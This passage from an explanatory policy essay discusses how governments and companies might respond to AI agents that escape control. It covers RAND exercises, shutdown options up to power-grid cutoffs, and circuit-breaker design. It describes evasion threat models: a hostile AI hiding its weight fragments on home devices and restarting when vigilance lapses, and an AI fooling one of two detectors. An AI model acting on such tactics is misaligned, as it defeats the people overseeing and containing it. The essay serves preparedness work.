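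They also wanted experts who could quickly examine an AI model, work out where it came from and tell whether an attack was deliberate. Most people with these skills work for AI companies. OpenAI's outside investigators needed six days even though they already knew where the agents came from, so a government starting without that information could take far longer.

In the second half, players in one run realized that the agents might have compromised the phone and computer networks needed to organize a response. They asked for a separate system they could trust. Players in every run wanted backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care, because the originals might be beyond repair.

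Players agreed less about the public's role. Some thought citizens should help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines, while others thought people would end up wrecking equipment the country needed. Players discussed this in two runs and reached no decision in either, though they agreed that the government would need a clear message either way.

In every run, players concluded that the United States would need to work with other countries, including China. Players wanted a private channel to Beijing that officials had set up and used before a crisis. The two governments would have some common ground, since China's AI safety framework also lists loss of control as a danger. But an official in Washington would still need to know whom to call, and the official who answered would need a reason to believe the warning was genuine.

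Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second half of the game because the agents had spread so far, which shows why players put so much emphasis on preparing beforehand. RAND had designed the agents to spread that far, so this isn't a forecast.

### From one run to the power grid

The options for responding get more drastic as an AI spreads. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* divides them into three classes. The mildest affect at most one data center, the next restrict important infrastructure, and the most severe shut that infrastructure down across whole countries. The table breaks these classes down further.

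| Measure | Who would probably decide | Main cost | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one run | Engineers on call | Lost work | Other agents keep going |
| Stop every copy of a model | The company's leaders | Weeks of delay and angry customers | Someone overlooks a copy, or one has left the company |
| Disconnect a data center | Its owner, perhaps at a government's request | Every customer in the building loses service | The agents also run elsewhere |
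| Cut networks and close many data centers | National governments | Widespread disruption to business and public services | The agents have spread to home computers or to countries that won't cooperate |
| Shut down power and factories | Heads of government | Billions of people could lose food, water or medical care | The AI has its own power, or returns with the electricity |

Disconnecting a single data center is technically simple. Staff can cut its network links, which keeps the agents from reaching anything outside and preserves the evidence. They can also cut the electricity, but backup generators usually start automatically, so someone has to switch those off too. It is harder to persuade an owner to cut off every customer over what might be a bug.

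Shutting down more than one data center costs much more. An AI in two data centers has probably spread to many others, so closing just a few may do little good. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* also warns that network and data-center shutdowns work only if the AI depends on equipment that the authorities can reach. A partial shutdown could still slow the AI, though some copies would probably keep spreading.

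Shutting off electricity would be the most forceful way for people to use their leverage over AI, and it would also do people the most harm. Suppose it would kill 10 million people, while a takeover would kill all 8 billion. If the shutdown were certain to work, it would save lives on average whenever the chance of a takeover was above one in 800. If it had only a 10% chance of working, the threshold would be one in 80.

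No responsible leader would cause a disaster because of a small estimated chance of AI takeover. Nobody can reliably tell a one-in-800 chance from one in 8,000, and an enemy could fake the evidence to trick a country into destroying itself. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* therefore calls for extremely strong verification and approval at the highest level, but says such verification may be impossible to get quickly. The decision would be easier for a country with plenty of stored food and medicine, because fewer people would die if the warning turned out to be false.

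Michael Vermeer of RAND has examined some last resorts, which the same framework summarizes. A "hunter-killer" AI would track down and remove the rogue AI, but it would probably need about as much freedom as its target, so people might end up with two AIs they couldn't control. "Digital vermin" would spread through computers and use up the resources the rogue AI needed, though Vermeer isn't sure they could compete. Governments could also try to shut down the whole internet, which Vermeer considers particularly difficult. Or they could explode nuclear weapons high above the ground to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Some players in the RAND exercises also suggested electromagnetic weapons.

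An AI could restart after a successful shutdown. In one example from *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a hostile AI splits its weights into pieces and hides them on people's home devices. A small program monitors the news and restarts the AI when people begin to relax their precautions. People could prevent this by leaving the networks off or replacing the equipment, but after weeks without the internet, they would be under great pressure to turn everything back on.

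### Which delays could planning remove?

Suppose a government discovers that AI agents have escaped from a company and are spreading. It takes one day to settle who has the legal authority to act, three days to find the data centers involved, seven to identify who is behind the attack and five to get help from other countries. If officials do these things one after another, they isolate the first data center after 11 days and get international help after 16.

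With preparation, institutions could settle in advance who has authority to act, and use an existing register of data centers to find the right ones in a day. They would isolate those immediately, without waiting to identify the attacker. If officials had already tested a channel to other governments, the last stage might take two days instead of five. Institutions would then take the first action after one day and have international help after nine or ten.

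The investigation still takes seven days, and it now accounts for most of the time before other countries help. More experts and better records could shorten it somewhat. But officials might still disagree about what the evidence meant, and other governments might suspect that the United States was hiding a cyberattack of its own.

Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They also want companies to write clear procedures for escalating a warning, practice them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. These recommendations are sensible, but a written procedure can fail in practice, and OpenAI already had one on September 20.

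Unannounced drills would give better evidence. A government could call the operators of ten data centers on a Sunday night, ask each to disconnect one building from the network, and time how long they took. It could then phone its counterparts abroad with a practice warning. These drills would measure part of R, which neither the RAND exercises nor the reporting laws do. The measured times would still be optimistic, because operators would know fairly soon that it was a drill and that nobody would sue them for obeying.

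### Letting machines pull the plug

Automatic shutdown could remove nearly all the human delay. OpenAI is working on a system that stops a test if the staff it alerts don't respond, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Other industries offer good precedents. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range, and parts of a power grid disconnect when its frequency becomes unstable.

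In all these cases, engineers know what normal readings look like, and operators can restart the system afterwards. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends such circuit breakers mainly for accidents, where the trouble stops once the systems are separated. It generally advises against using them to shut down critical infrastructure, where a false alarm could be catastrophic.

False alarms would be common if many data centers used automatic shutdown. Suppose a detector checks each data center once a minute and gives a false alarm once in a million checks. With about 526,000 minutes in a year, each data center would shut down needlessly about once every two years. A country with 1,000 data centers would average more than one false shutdown a day.

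Requiring two independent detectors to agree would almost eliminate false alarms. But if each detector catches 90% of real cases, both would catch only 81% of them. An AI trying to hide would also need to fool only one detector, so requiring agreement makes deliberate deception easier.

Attackers could target the shutdown switch. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* says that a damaged circuit breaker should disconnect the system by default, so that an AI can't keep running by breaking it. The same design would let a criminal or an enemy state turn off a data center by damaging its breaker. If hospitals depended on that data center, the attack could kill patients even if no AI had misbehaved. Some RAND players raised concerns about the security of shutdown switches and their effect on civil rights, and some wanted switches physically built into machines so that compromised software couldn't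 override them.

An automatic switch can also make people slower to respond if they trust it too much, as may have happened on September 20. A company could reduce this risk by having the switch report whether the agent has stopped, and by requiring the person on call to stop it by hand if no confirmation arrives within a minute.
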